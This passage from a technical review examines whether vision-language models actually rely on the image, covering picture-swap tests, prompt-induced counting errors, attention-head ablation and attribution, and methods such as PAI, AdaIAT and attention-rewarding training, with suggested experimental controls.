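| Removed | Deleted | 12 | 13 | 40 |

The first two rows are the same in all three cases, so removing the image can't distinguish the cases. The third row separates a model that can return to the image from one that can't. The experimenter would also have to delete intermediate results such as "the area is 12", which still contains information from the diagram after the side lengths are deleted.

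A related test keeps the written observations and makes them wrong by changing the image.

### Changing the image after the model has reasoned about it

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, built 800 pairs of similar pictures with different correct answers to the same question. In their test, VisualSwap, they let a model reason about the first picture, then replace it with the second and add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. Both pictures have the same resolution, so the number of image tokens doesn't change. After a swap, only the answer for the new picture counts as correct. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, in percent.

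| Condition | Instruct version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | 81.1 | 88.8 |
| Swap, then the model's own reasoning includes a check | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Swap, then the user asks for a check | 77.9 | 85.4 |

In all the model families Shi and colleagues tested, the thinking version, which is trained for long reasoning, does much worse after the swap. The new pictures aren't much harder, since each model's accuracy on the two sets differed by at most 6.3 points when it saw them separately. The paper gives 88.8 percent as the accuracy on the new pictures in one place, but elsewhere it gives that figure for the original pictures and 84.4 percent for the new ones. Even with the lower figure, the drop is 50 points.

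Two further controls support the result. Accuracy on the new picture fell as Shi and colleagues kept more of the original reasoning, which suggests that the written text caused the low accuracy. The thinking version's accuracy was also about the same, 35.3 percent, when they swapped the picture at a point where the model had spontaneously written something like "wait", so the inserted sentence doesn't explain the low accuracy.

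The model recovers when a user asks it to check the image, so it can still read the new picture with all the old reasoning in its context. It usually doesn't do so when its own text prompts the check. In terms of the two explanations, the model relies on what it has written and seldom corrects it from the image, but it can still use the image. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) similarly describes reasoning about an earlier image as a textual shortcut that remains available after the image changes.

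Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In layer 55 of the thinking version, the score for attention to the image rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own check, and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's request. The second increase is about twice as large, mainly because it starts from a lower level. In layer 57, attention was nearly the same after both kinds of check (1.20 and 1.21), although accuracy differed by 51 points. The amount of attention in these layers therefore explains little of the accuracy gap. A user's request may also signal that the earlier answer was wrong, which could lead the model to rely less on its own text.

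Changing the image in the middle of a response is unnatural. In ordinary use the image stays the same, so it is often reasonable for a model to rely on its earlier observations. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?*, avoided this problem by leaving the image unchanged. They studied contradictions that four reasoning models produced on their own, such as stating first that a sign points left and later that it points right. Such contradictions appeared in 42 percent of responses.

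They took one correct and one wrong observation from the same response, added both to the end of the reasoning, and let the model answer with the image still available. Accuracy was 82.8 percent when the correct observation came last and 20.9 percent when the wrong one did. As a control, they replaced the second observation with an unrelated one of similar length. The answer then followed the first observation, so the model could still use it despite the text that came after it.

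Adding a sentence that pointed out the conflict, without revealing which observation was right, raised accuracy from 20.9 to 66.6 percent when the wrong observation came last. When the correct one came last, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 81.8 percent. The model may have used the image again or re-evaluated its earlier text. Repeating the test without the image would show which.

Their data also offer some support for the idea that models write down what they need. In 91 percent of responses, a later reference to the image repeated an earlier observation, while only 20 percent contained a later reference that added information. But later observations were no more accurate than earlier ones, so a model can return to the image repeatedly without correcting what it wrote.

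### Contradicting the image in the prompt

A false claim in the prompt tests whether the model relies more on the user's words or on the image. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) first asked three models to count the objects in photographs and kept the photographs that each model counted correctly. They then overstated the number by one to five, for example by asking the models to describe "the four waterlilies" when there were three.

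The first question is the control, because it shows that the model can get the right number from the picture. With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number and followed the prompt in about 20 to 40 percent of cases, mostly when the prompt's number was off by one. With more than four objects, they followed the prompt in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases, however large the error, and one model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

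Rudman and colleagues suggest that models follow the prompt over the image when they are less confident in the count. When asked directly, the models gave the true number a lower probability once there were more than four objects, though they still answered correctly. The link was weaker at the level of individual images, where the correlation between this probability and following the prompt was 0.46 in Janus-Pro, 0.37 in Qwen2-VL and 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision.

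### Switching off attention heads

The most fine-grained tests remove part of the model's computation. The simplest way is to set an attention head's output to zero, but this can give later layers an input they would never normally receive. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over many examples, which removes what is specific to the current input and keeps the output at a typical size.

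Rudman and colleagues mean-ablated one head at a time and counted how often the model changed its answer from the prompted number to the true one. They then ablated the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models.

| Share of responses, in percent | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the false number, before | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
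| Follows the false number, after | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| Gives the true number, before | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Gives the true number, after | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Correct when asked directly, before | 76.9 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Correct when asked directly, after | 81.2 | 79.3 | 79.4 |

The last two rows show that switching off these heads doesn't damage ordinary counting. The true number doesn't appear in the misleading prompt, so the rise from about 40 to over 70 percent is good evidence that the answers now rely on the image. When the prompt gave a false colour, such as purple for a yellow banana, switching off the same heads lowered the share of responses that adopted it from 99 to 5 percent in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80 to 20 in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 in Janus-Pro.

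Many of the heads are in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same underlying language model and share five of their ten most effective heads, including the top two. The copying therefore probably comes from the language model, not from how it was connected to images.

The attention patterns of these heads showed no consistent relation to whether the model copied the prompt, so looking at attention would not have identified them. Switching them off raised attention to the image in other layers. The largest increase in any layer was smaller in Janus-Pro (0.04) than in LLaVA-OneVision (0.12), but the share of responses that followed the prompt fell more in Janus-Pro (54 points) than in LLaVA-OneVision (41 points). The size of the change in attention is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour.

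### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

Switching off one head at a time can miss important heads, because others may compensate. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, where they asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the path from the image in a single head rarely changed the score of the correct word by more than 5 percent.

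They therefore blocked many random groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to the results, a method they call head attribution:

$$\hat{\pi}(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

Each entry of x is 1 if the corresponding head is intact and 0 if its image path is blocked. The value π is the correct word's score, rescaled to be 1 with all heads intact and 0 with all blocked. The coefficients θ estimate how much each head contributes.

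Suppose either of two heads can supply the object's identity, so the score is 1 if at least one is intact and 0 if both are blocked. Blocking either head alone has no effect, so both would seem unimportant if tested one at a time. Across the four possible combinations, the score averages 1 when the first head is intact and 0.5 when it is blocked. The difference, 0.5, is the first head's coefficient, and the second head's is the same.

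To compare ways of ranking heads, Kim and colleagues blocked every image path, then restored heads in the order each method gave until the score exceeded 0.8. Ranking by coefficient required fewer heads than ranking by image attention, ranking by individual effect, or choosing at random. They found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little.

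This seems to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.58 that Cheng and colleagues found between a head's image share and the size of its effect. They estimated each head's effect with all others intact, used yes-or-no questions, and ignored the effect's direction, any of which could help explain the discrepancy.

Attention was a better guide to which parts of the image mattered. When Kim and colleagues applied the same regression to image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients correlated with attention weights at 0.70. Many tokens with high attention still contributed nothing, and some background tokens contributed a lot.

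They also tested which text tokens receive the image information. Keeping only the paths to the last token and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn preserved 97.7 percent of the score that the most important heads produced. The question's tokens received almost no image information, whereas Huynh and colleagues found that information from irrelevant images reached the answer mainly through text tokens. The results may differ because naming one obvious object doesn't require the indirect path that a question about several images does.

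### Maps that don't use attention weights

Token activation maps show which image regions match a generated word without using attention weights directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, multiply the final vector of each image token by the output layer's weights for that word and keep the positive values. This is close to applying the logit lens to the image tokens. Earlier words can affect the map, so the map for "fork" may also highlight a plate the caption has just mentioned. To correct for this, the method subtracts a weighted average of the earlier words' maps and then filters out noise.

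Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't change the model's input or its computation. They evaluate the maps by their overlap with the outlines of objects, which tests whether the maps are plausible rather than faithful. They argue that altering the image is a poor test for multimodal models because the generated text changes too. Teacher forcing avoids this problem by holding the text fixed, so an experimenter can cover the region that the map highlights and measure how much more the log-probability of "fork" falls than when they cover an equal area elsewhere.

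In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of map to diagnose the errors models make when comparing two nearly identical pictures. In some cases, attention missed the region that differed and the model seemed to guess. In others, attention fell on the right region but the model described the difference wrongly. The maps can suggest which kind of error occurred, but showing whether the model used that region requires changing it and checking the answer.

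## Raising attention to the image and what the results show

Since 2024, many methods have tried to reduce hallucination by raising attention to the image while the model writes, and they often succeed. Although these methods change the attention weights directly, their success doesn't prove that low attention to the image caused the errors. Hallucination also falls when a method raises attention to generated text, which leaves less for the image, and one simple way of raising image attention makes hallucination slightly worse.

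### How PAI works

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*, began by testing the language prior. They took captions in which three models had hallucinated objects, removed the photograph, and had each model continue from the text just before the hallucinated object. In a substantial share of cases, the model generated the same object within ten tokens. They attribute this to neglect of the image.

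Their method, PAI (Pay Attention to Image), has two parts. The first raises the score s of every image token before the softmax:

$$s'_j=s_j+\alpha\,|s_j|$$

The second runs the model again without the image and subtracts part of that prediction:

$$p=\gamma\,p(y\mid\text{image, text})-(\gamma-1)\,p(y\mid\text{text})$$

With γ = 1.1, a word that has a probability of 0.60 with the image and 0.55 without it gets 0.605. If its probability without the image is only 0.05, it gets 0.655.

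The table shows how the first part affects a made-up head when α = 0.5. The last two columns show the kinds of change that two later studies make.

| Token | Score | Unchanged | PAI | Generated text raised | Start token removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 3 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Patch showing the oven | 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Patch showing a wall | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
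| Generated text | 2 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| **Image share** | | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

PAI raises the oven patch's score from 2 to 3, so its unnormalised weight grows from 7.4 to 20.1. The wall's score rises from −1 to −0.5. The image's share of attention almost doubles, and the generated text's share falls by about a quarter, although its score hasn't changed.

Liu and colleagues describe PAI as strengthening the model's original attention pattern, which is true only for positive scores. Scores of 1 and 3 move further apart, to 1.5 and 4.5, but scores of −3 and −1 move closer together, to −1.5 and −0.5. A head with negative image scores therefore spreads its attention more evenly over the picture.

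### Fewer hallucinations, and fewer objects

On 500 MSCOCO photographs, PAI lowered CHAIR_s from 46.6 to 24.8 percent in LLaVA-1.5, from 32.8 to 26.3 in MiniGPT-4 and from 51.2 to 37.6 in Shikra. In LLaVA-1.5, most of the gain seems to come from the attention change, because varying γ between 1.1 and 2.0 made little difference. The results depend heavily on α, the strength of the attention change.

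| α in LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI off | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

At α = 0.7, the output broke down and Liu and colleagues stopped the experiment. Object F1 combines precision and recall for the objects a caption names. If precision is one minus CHAIR_i, the F1 scores imply that captions named about 68 percent of the real objects without PAI, 62 percent at α = 0.5 and 47 percent at 0.6. Hallucination therefore fell partly because captions named fewer objects.

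The loss is moderate at the recommended strength. GPT-4V rated LLaVA's captions of 50 photographs for accuracy and detail on a scale of 1 to 10. PAI raised accuracy from 5.62 to 6.46, while detail barely changed, from 5.24 to 5.36.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding 1 to the score of every image token. In the worked example, this gives an image share of 0.43, the same as PAI. But in LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised CHAIR_s from 46.2 to 52.8 percent, while PAI lowered it to 23.4. For any given scores, adding a constant raises the image share in every head, so more attention to the image is not enough to reduce hallucination. PAI distributes the increase differently over patches and heads, and may also have produced a larger increase. Without the image share under each method, we can't tell which difference matters.

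### Repetition, and the opposite change

PAI can also make captions repetitive. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the caption describes a bench's position twice in almost the same words. *AdaIAT* attributes such repetition to reduced attention to the generated text, which keeps the model from taking account of what it has already described. It measures repetition with Distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total. PAI lowered this from 0.60 to 0.50 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. On another dataset, Self-BLEU, which measures overlap within the generated text, rose from 0.058 to 0.242.

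Repetition can lower the hallucination rate without improving the model's ability to interpret the image. When a caption describes the same clock tower twice, fewer words are left for mentioning objects that aren't there.

The paper's remedy is to raise attention to generated text, based on its finding that real object words give each generated token 1.5 to 2.5 times as much attention as hallucinated ones do. Unlike the total that PAS uses, this per-token average tends to fall as the text grows. Hallucinated words appear later in the text, which could explain much of the difference.

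The basic version, IAT, applies PAI's formula to generated tokens in layers 5 to 18. AdaIAT applies the formula only when a layer's attention to the text is unusually low, and uses a different strength for each head. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 photographs.

| Method | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Object F1 | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 13.3 | 77.9 | 0.60 |
| PAI | 31.8 | 7.8 | 77.7 | 0.50 |
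| IAT | 29.8 | 9.0 | 76.8 | 0.61 |
| AdaIAT | 31.4 | 8.3 | 79.4 | 0.60 |

The paper reports that AdaIAT reduces CHAIR_s by 35.8 percent and CHAIR_i by 37.1 percent. PAI does about as well by raising attention to the image. For given attention scores, IAT and AdaIAT must lower the image share in every head they change, as in the worked example, where it falls from 0.22 to 0.16. If too little attention to the image were the main cause of these hallucinations, IAT and AdaIAT should have increased them.

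All the gains are smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where CHAIR_s fell from 33.6 to 32.0 percent with PAI and to 28.4 with AdaIAT. Raising attention to text can also ruin the output. When IAT covered layers 5 to 31 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 1.1 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object, the best CHAIR result of any version, but Distinct-1 was 0.036 and object F1 was 30.3.

### Attention held by the system prompt

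A third option is to take attention from the system prompt. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* examines models' tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question. It counts everything before the image, including the start token, as system tokens. It moves all attention from one group of tokens to another in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows results on HallusionBench, where "yes" is correct for 42.2 percent of the questions.

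| Change | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 89.8 |
| PAI, not limited to these layers | 45.6 | 90.2 |
| System attention deleted | 45.7 | 89.3 |
| Moved from question to image | 47.2 | 83.4 |
| Moved from system to image | 51.5 | 65.8 |
| Moved from system to question | 58.0 | 39.1 |

The most effective change gives the image no extra attention in these layers. Deleting the attention to system tokens has almost no effect, which is expected if most of it goes to a sink token with a short value vector. Moving that attention to other tokens increases their contributions.

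On Winoground, which asks whether a caption fits an image, dividing the attention given to system tokens between the image and the question raised accuracy from 53.4 to 57.9 percent. The paper concludes that the image and the question both receive too little attention because the system tokens take so much. A simpler possibility is that the change makes the model say "no" more often, whatever the picture shows. The reported rates imply that the model accepted fewer false captions after the change (68 percent, down from 92), but also fewer true ones (83 percent, down from 99).

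One can estimate how well the model tells true captions from false ones by assuming that its leaning toward "yes" follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of caption. The curves are then 0.84 standard deviations apart before the change and 0.51 after it. By this estimate, the higher accuracy comes from a better balance of "yes" and "no" answers, and the model distinguishes the captions no better than before.

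Two other results fit this explanation. On MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely, the same change lowered accuracy from 79.0 to 72.8 percent. On NaturalBench, it raised accuracy from 60.2 to 66.0 percent for yes-or-no questions, but only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent for questions with the options A and B. The paper instead suggests that system attention promotes coarse representations, which are good enough for recognising a landmark but not for comparing similar captions. Comparing the change with a direct adjustment of the threshold between "yes" and "no" would help decide between the two explanations.

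The effect may also be specific to certain models. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, dividing the system attention between image and question no longer gave consistent gains, and in Qwen2-VL-7B the gains never exceeded 0.5 percent.

### Why opposite changes can both help

In the worked example, raising attention to either the oven patch or the generated text reduces the start token's share from 0.57 to 0.42. If the start token passes on almost nothing, either change enlarges the head's total contribution. PAI and IAT may therefore share a benefit that depends little on whether the extra attention goes to the image or to text. The system-prompt results are consistent with this, but they concern yes-or-no answers and mostly the last eight layers, so the idea still needs testing on captions.

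Generated text can also carry image content. *AdaIAT* offers this explanation, arguing that the text already contains the image information that matters for the task. Raising attention to the generated text could then make better use of the image, even though the image tokens receive less attention. But it could also strengthen a mistake the model has already written.

A third possibility is that both changes make the model more cautious. Suppose a caption names eight real objects and two absent ones. If a change removes one of each, CHAIR_i falls from 20 percent to 12.5 percent, although the model is no better at telling real objects from absent ones. Measuring only object F1 could miss this, because gains in precision can offset losses in recall.

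Each of these explanations could be true even if the hallucinated word had received enough image attention before the change. The model might have attended strongly to a cupboard door and misread it as a microwave, and raising attention to the image could still remove the word by changing the words that lead up to it. A fall in hallucination shows that the attention weights affect the output, but not whether anything was wrong with them originally, or what it was. The same applies to methods that act on the text route, such as Cheng and colleagues' gating.

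### Showing the image again

For reasoning models, showing the image again is a more natural intervention. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* inserts either the image or a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at four points in the reasoning. Both insertions immediately and sharply raised attention to the image. Across the benchmarks, showing the image again raised accuracy by about 1.5 percent over ordinary reasoning.

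On four benchmarks, Vision-R1 averaged 50.4 percent without help, 51.0 with the sentence and 51.7 with the repeated image. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because repeating the image also adds hundreds of tokens, brings the image closer to the current position, and lets image tokens take up information from the question and the reasoning so far. Inserting a blank image and a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the gain comes from the interruption itself.

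The paper's case for "visual forgetting" also rests on an analysis of Vision-R1's errors, in which GPT-5 classified 55 percent as perceptual and 33 percent as logical. For many of the perceptual errors, the model gave the right answer when forced to stop reasoning earlier. But the paper counts an error as recoverable if the model answers correctly at any of several stopping points, a measure it calls loose. A model that guessed independently among four options at five stopping points would be right at least once 76 percent of the time.

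Its training method, VAPO, tests perception directly. GPT-5 writes true and false statements about each training image, and the model has to judge them at 20 points in its reasoning. Correct judgements earn a reward, and later ones count for more, but the model gets this reward only if its final answer is also correct. This condition prevents the model from earning the reward with trivially short reasoning.

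The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1 percent on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for the best earlier model tested. VAPO's reward depends on what the model can read from the image, and attention alone can't guarantee that the model can read what is there. Still, Shi and colleagues showed by swapping pictures that a model able to check a statement when asked doesn't necessarily check its own reasoning.

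### Training that rewards visual focus

Other methods reward an internal measure of visual focus. In VGPO, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, calculate how similar each generated token's hidden state h is to μ, the average hidden state of the image tokens:

$$\rho_t=\frac{1}{2}\left(\cos(h_t,\mu)+1\right)$$

Reinforcement learning makes the tokens of correct responses more likely and those of wrong responses less likely. VGPO strengthens this effect for tokens with a high ρ, especially in the second half of a response, and for responses with a high total. The multiplier applies to wrong responses too, so a visually focused token in a wrong response gets a larger penalty. This makes VGPO harder to exploit than a bonus for focus would be. But the total grows with length, so a longer response can score higher even if its average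 ρ is lower. A response of 200 tokens with an average ρ of 0.6 scores 120, while one of 150 tokens with an average of 0.7 scores 105.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 65.3 percent over ten benchmarks when trained with VGPO, and 62.2 percent with the same kind of reinforcement learning without it. Weighting tokens by the model's uncertainty instead, with no measure of visual focus, gave 64.1 percent, so more than half of the gain is available without rewarding visual focus. When VGPO applied its extra emphasis to the whole response instead of the second half, the average fell to 53.5 percent. The paper also acknowledges that late steps may be calculation that doesn't need the image.

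Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, reward attention itself. One of their three visual rewards compares the average image attention in the final layer at the end of a response with that at the start:

$$r_{\text{mem}}=1+(\mu_{\text{end}}-\mu_{\text{start}})$$

The other two rewards are for naming visible things, preferably late in the response, and for directing image attention to the relevant region. With all three rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.6 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 54.8 after training on correct answers alone. The average fell to 56.5 without the reward for sustained attention, 55.9 without the one for naming things, and 55.5 without the one for the relevant region.

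The model can raise r_mem by attending less to the image at the start, without attending more at the end. The reward is 0.94 if attention falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but 1.00 if it is 0.04 throughout. The reward for naming things has a similar weakness, since a model could repeat the names of visible objects late in the response whether or not it needs them.

### When the measure rises without more reliance

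Attention to the image may indicate fairly well how much an ordinary model relies on it, but stop doing so once training rewards attention. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.1 to an image patch whose value vector has a length of 2. Training then moves another 0.3 of the head's attention to an image sink whose value vector has a length of 0.05. The image's share of attention rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but its summed contribution rises only from 0.20 to 0.215. Training could also raise attention in layers that have little effect on the answer.

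Remember-R1 is particularly exposed to this problem because it measures attention only in the final layer. In the models Sammani and Deligiannis tested, removing the image from the last five layers hardly changed accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that training slows the decline in attention to the image, but this is close to what they rewarded. They don't test whether the answers depend more on the image. The higher accuracy is independent evidence that the training helps, but better use of the image is only one possible reason.

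### Att-CoT checks reliance separately

In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train models to attend to the image, then test the models' reliance on it by changing it. Their method, Att-CoT, adds two terms to the ordinary objective for training on written reasoning. One rewards attention to image tokens at every reasoning step, and the other discourages the model from settling on an answer early.

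Their visual dependence score replaces the image with an all-zero one while keeping the text fixed:

$$\text{Vis-Dep}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log \ell_t^{\text{image}}-\log \ell_t^{\text{zero}}\right)$$

Here ℓ_t is the average probability of the correct answer's tokens after t tokens of reasoning. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.41 means the real image multiplies this probability by about 1.5.

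Sinha and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks. Visual dependence was higher with Att-CoT than with ordinary training in 17 of the 18 cases. But ordinary training often lowers visual dependence, and in nine of the 18 cases the score with Att-CoT was still below the original model's. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ChartQA, the score was 0.97 originally, 0.60 after ordinary training and 0.83 with Att-CoT.

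They also selected 500 questions that every trained version answered correctly and hid the part of each picture that contained the evidence. The table shows how much confidence in the original answer dropped.

| Benchmark | Questions | Ordinary training | Att-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple 3D scenes) | 350 | 28.1 | 59.9 |
| ChartQA | 150 | 15.6 | 44.2 |

This is the best evidence in these studies that training on attention can go together with greater reliance on the relevant part of the image. A control that hid an equally large area elsewhere would strengthen it, since Att-CoT might have made the model more sensitive to any damage to the image.

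Another result shows that attention and reliance can be only loosely connected. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on CLEVR, Sinha and colleagues trained a version with only the attention term. The ratio of the answer tokens' image attention to that of the reasoning tokens fell from 0.386 to 0.244, so relatively more of the image attention came during the reasoning. Visual dependence rose only from 0.41 to 0.43, although accuracy improved from 84.2 to 85.6 percent. Sinha and colleagues don't give hidden-region results for this version, so it is unclear how much the attention term contributed to the large drops in confidence.

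### Controls for an attention intervention

The most informative control is to repeat the intervention with an unrelated photograph. If raising attention to that photograph removes as many hallucinations as raising attention to the original, the original's content can't be the reason for the reduction. The experimenter should still judge the captions against the original photograph and count how many of its objects they name, since a model describing an unrelated photograph will omit many of them.

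Experiments also need to move the same amount of attention in every run. An experimenter could take 0.15 of the attention from the start token and give it to the relevant patches in one run, to random patches in a second, and to generated text in a third. This would separate the benefit of attending to the right evidence from the benefit of taking attention away from the start token, which acts as a sink. The results should include the image's share of attention after each change.

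Experimenters need to compare captions at the same length and the same recall of real objects, and report repetition separately. For yes-or-no answers, they need a control in which they shift only the threshold for answering "yes" until the share of "yes" answers is the same.

An experimenter can test whether low attention to the image caused the hallucinations by recording image attention at each hallucinated word before raising it. If low attention was the cause, raising it should mainly correct the words that had the least image attention compared with other words at similar positions. If it corrects high-attention errors just as often, low attention explains little about the hallucinations.

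Testing whether training with an attention term makes answers rely more on the image requires a second run on the same data without that term, and a measure of reliance that is not part of the reward. One option is to hide the relevant region and, separately, an equal area elsewhere, and measure how much the answer's log-probability drops each time. If the term increases reliance on the relevant region, the drop should be larger than in the second run only when that region is hidden.
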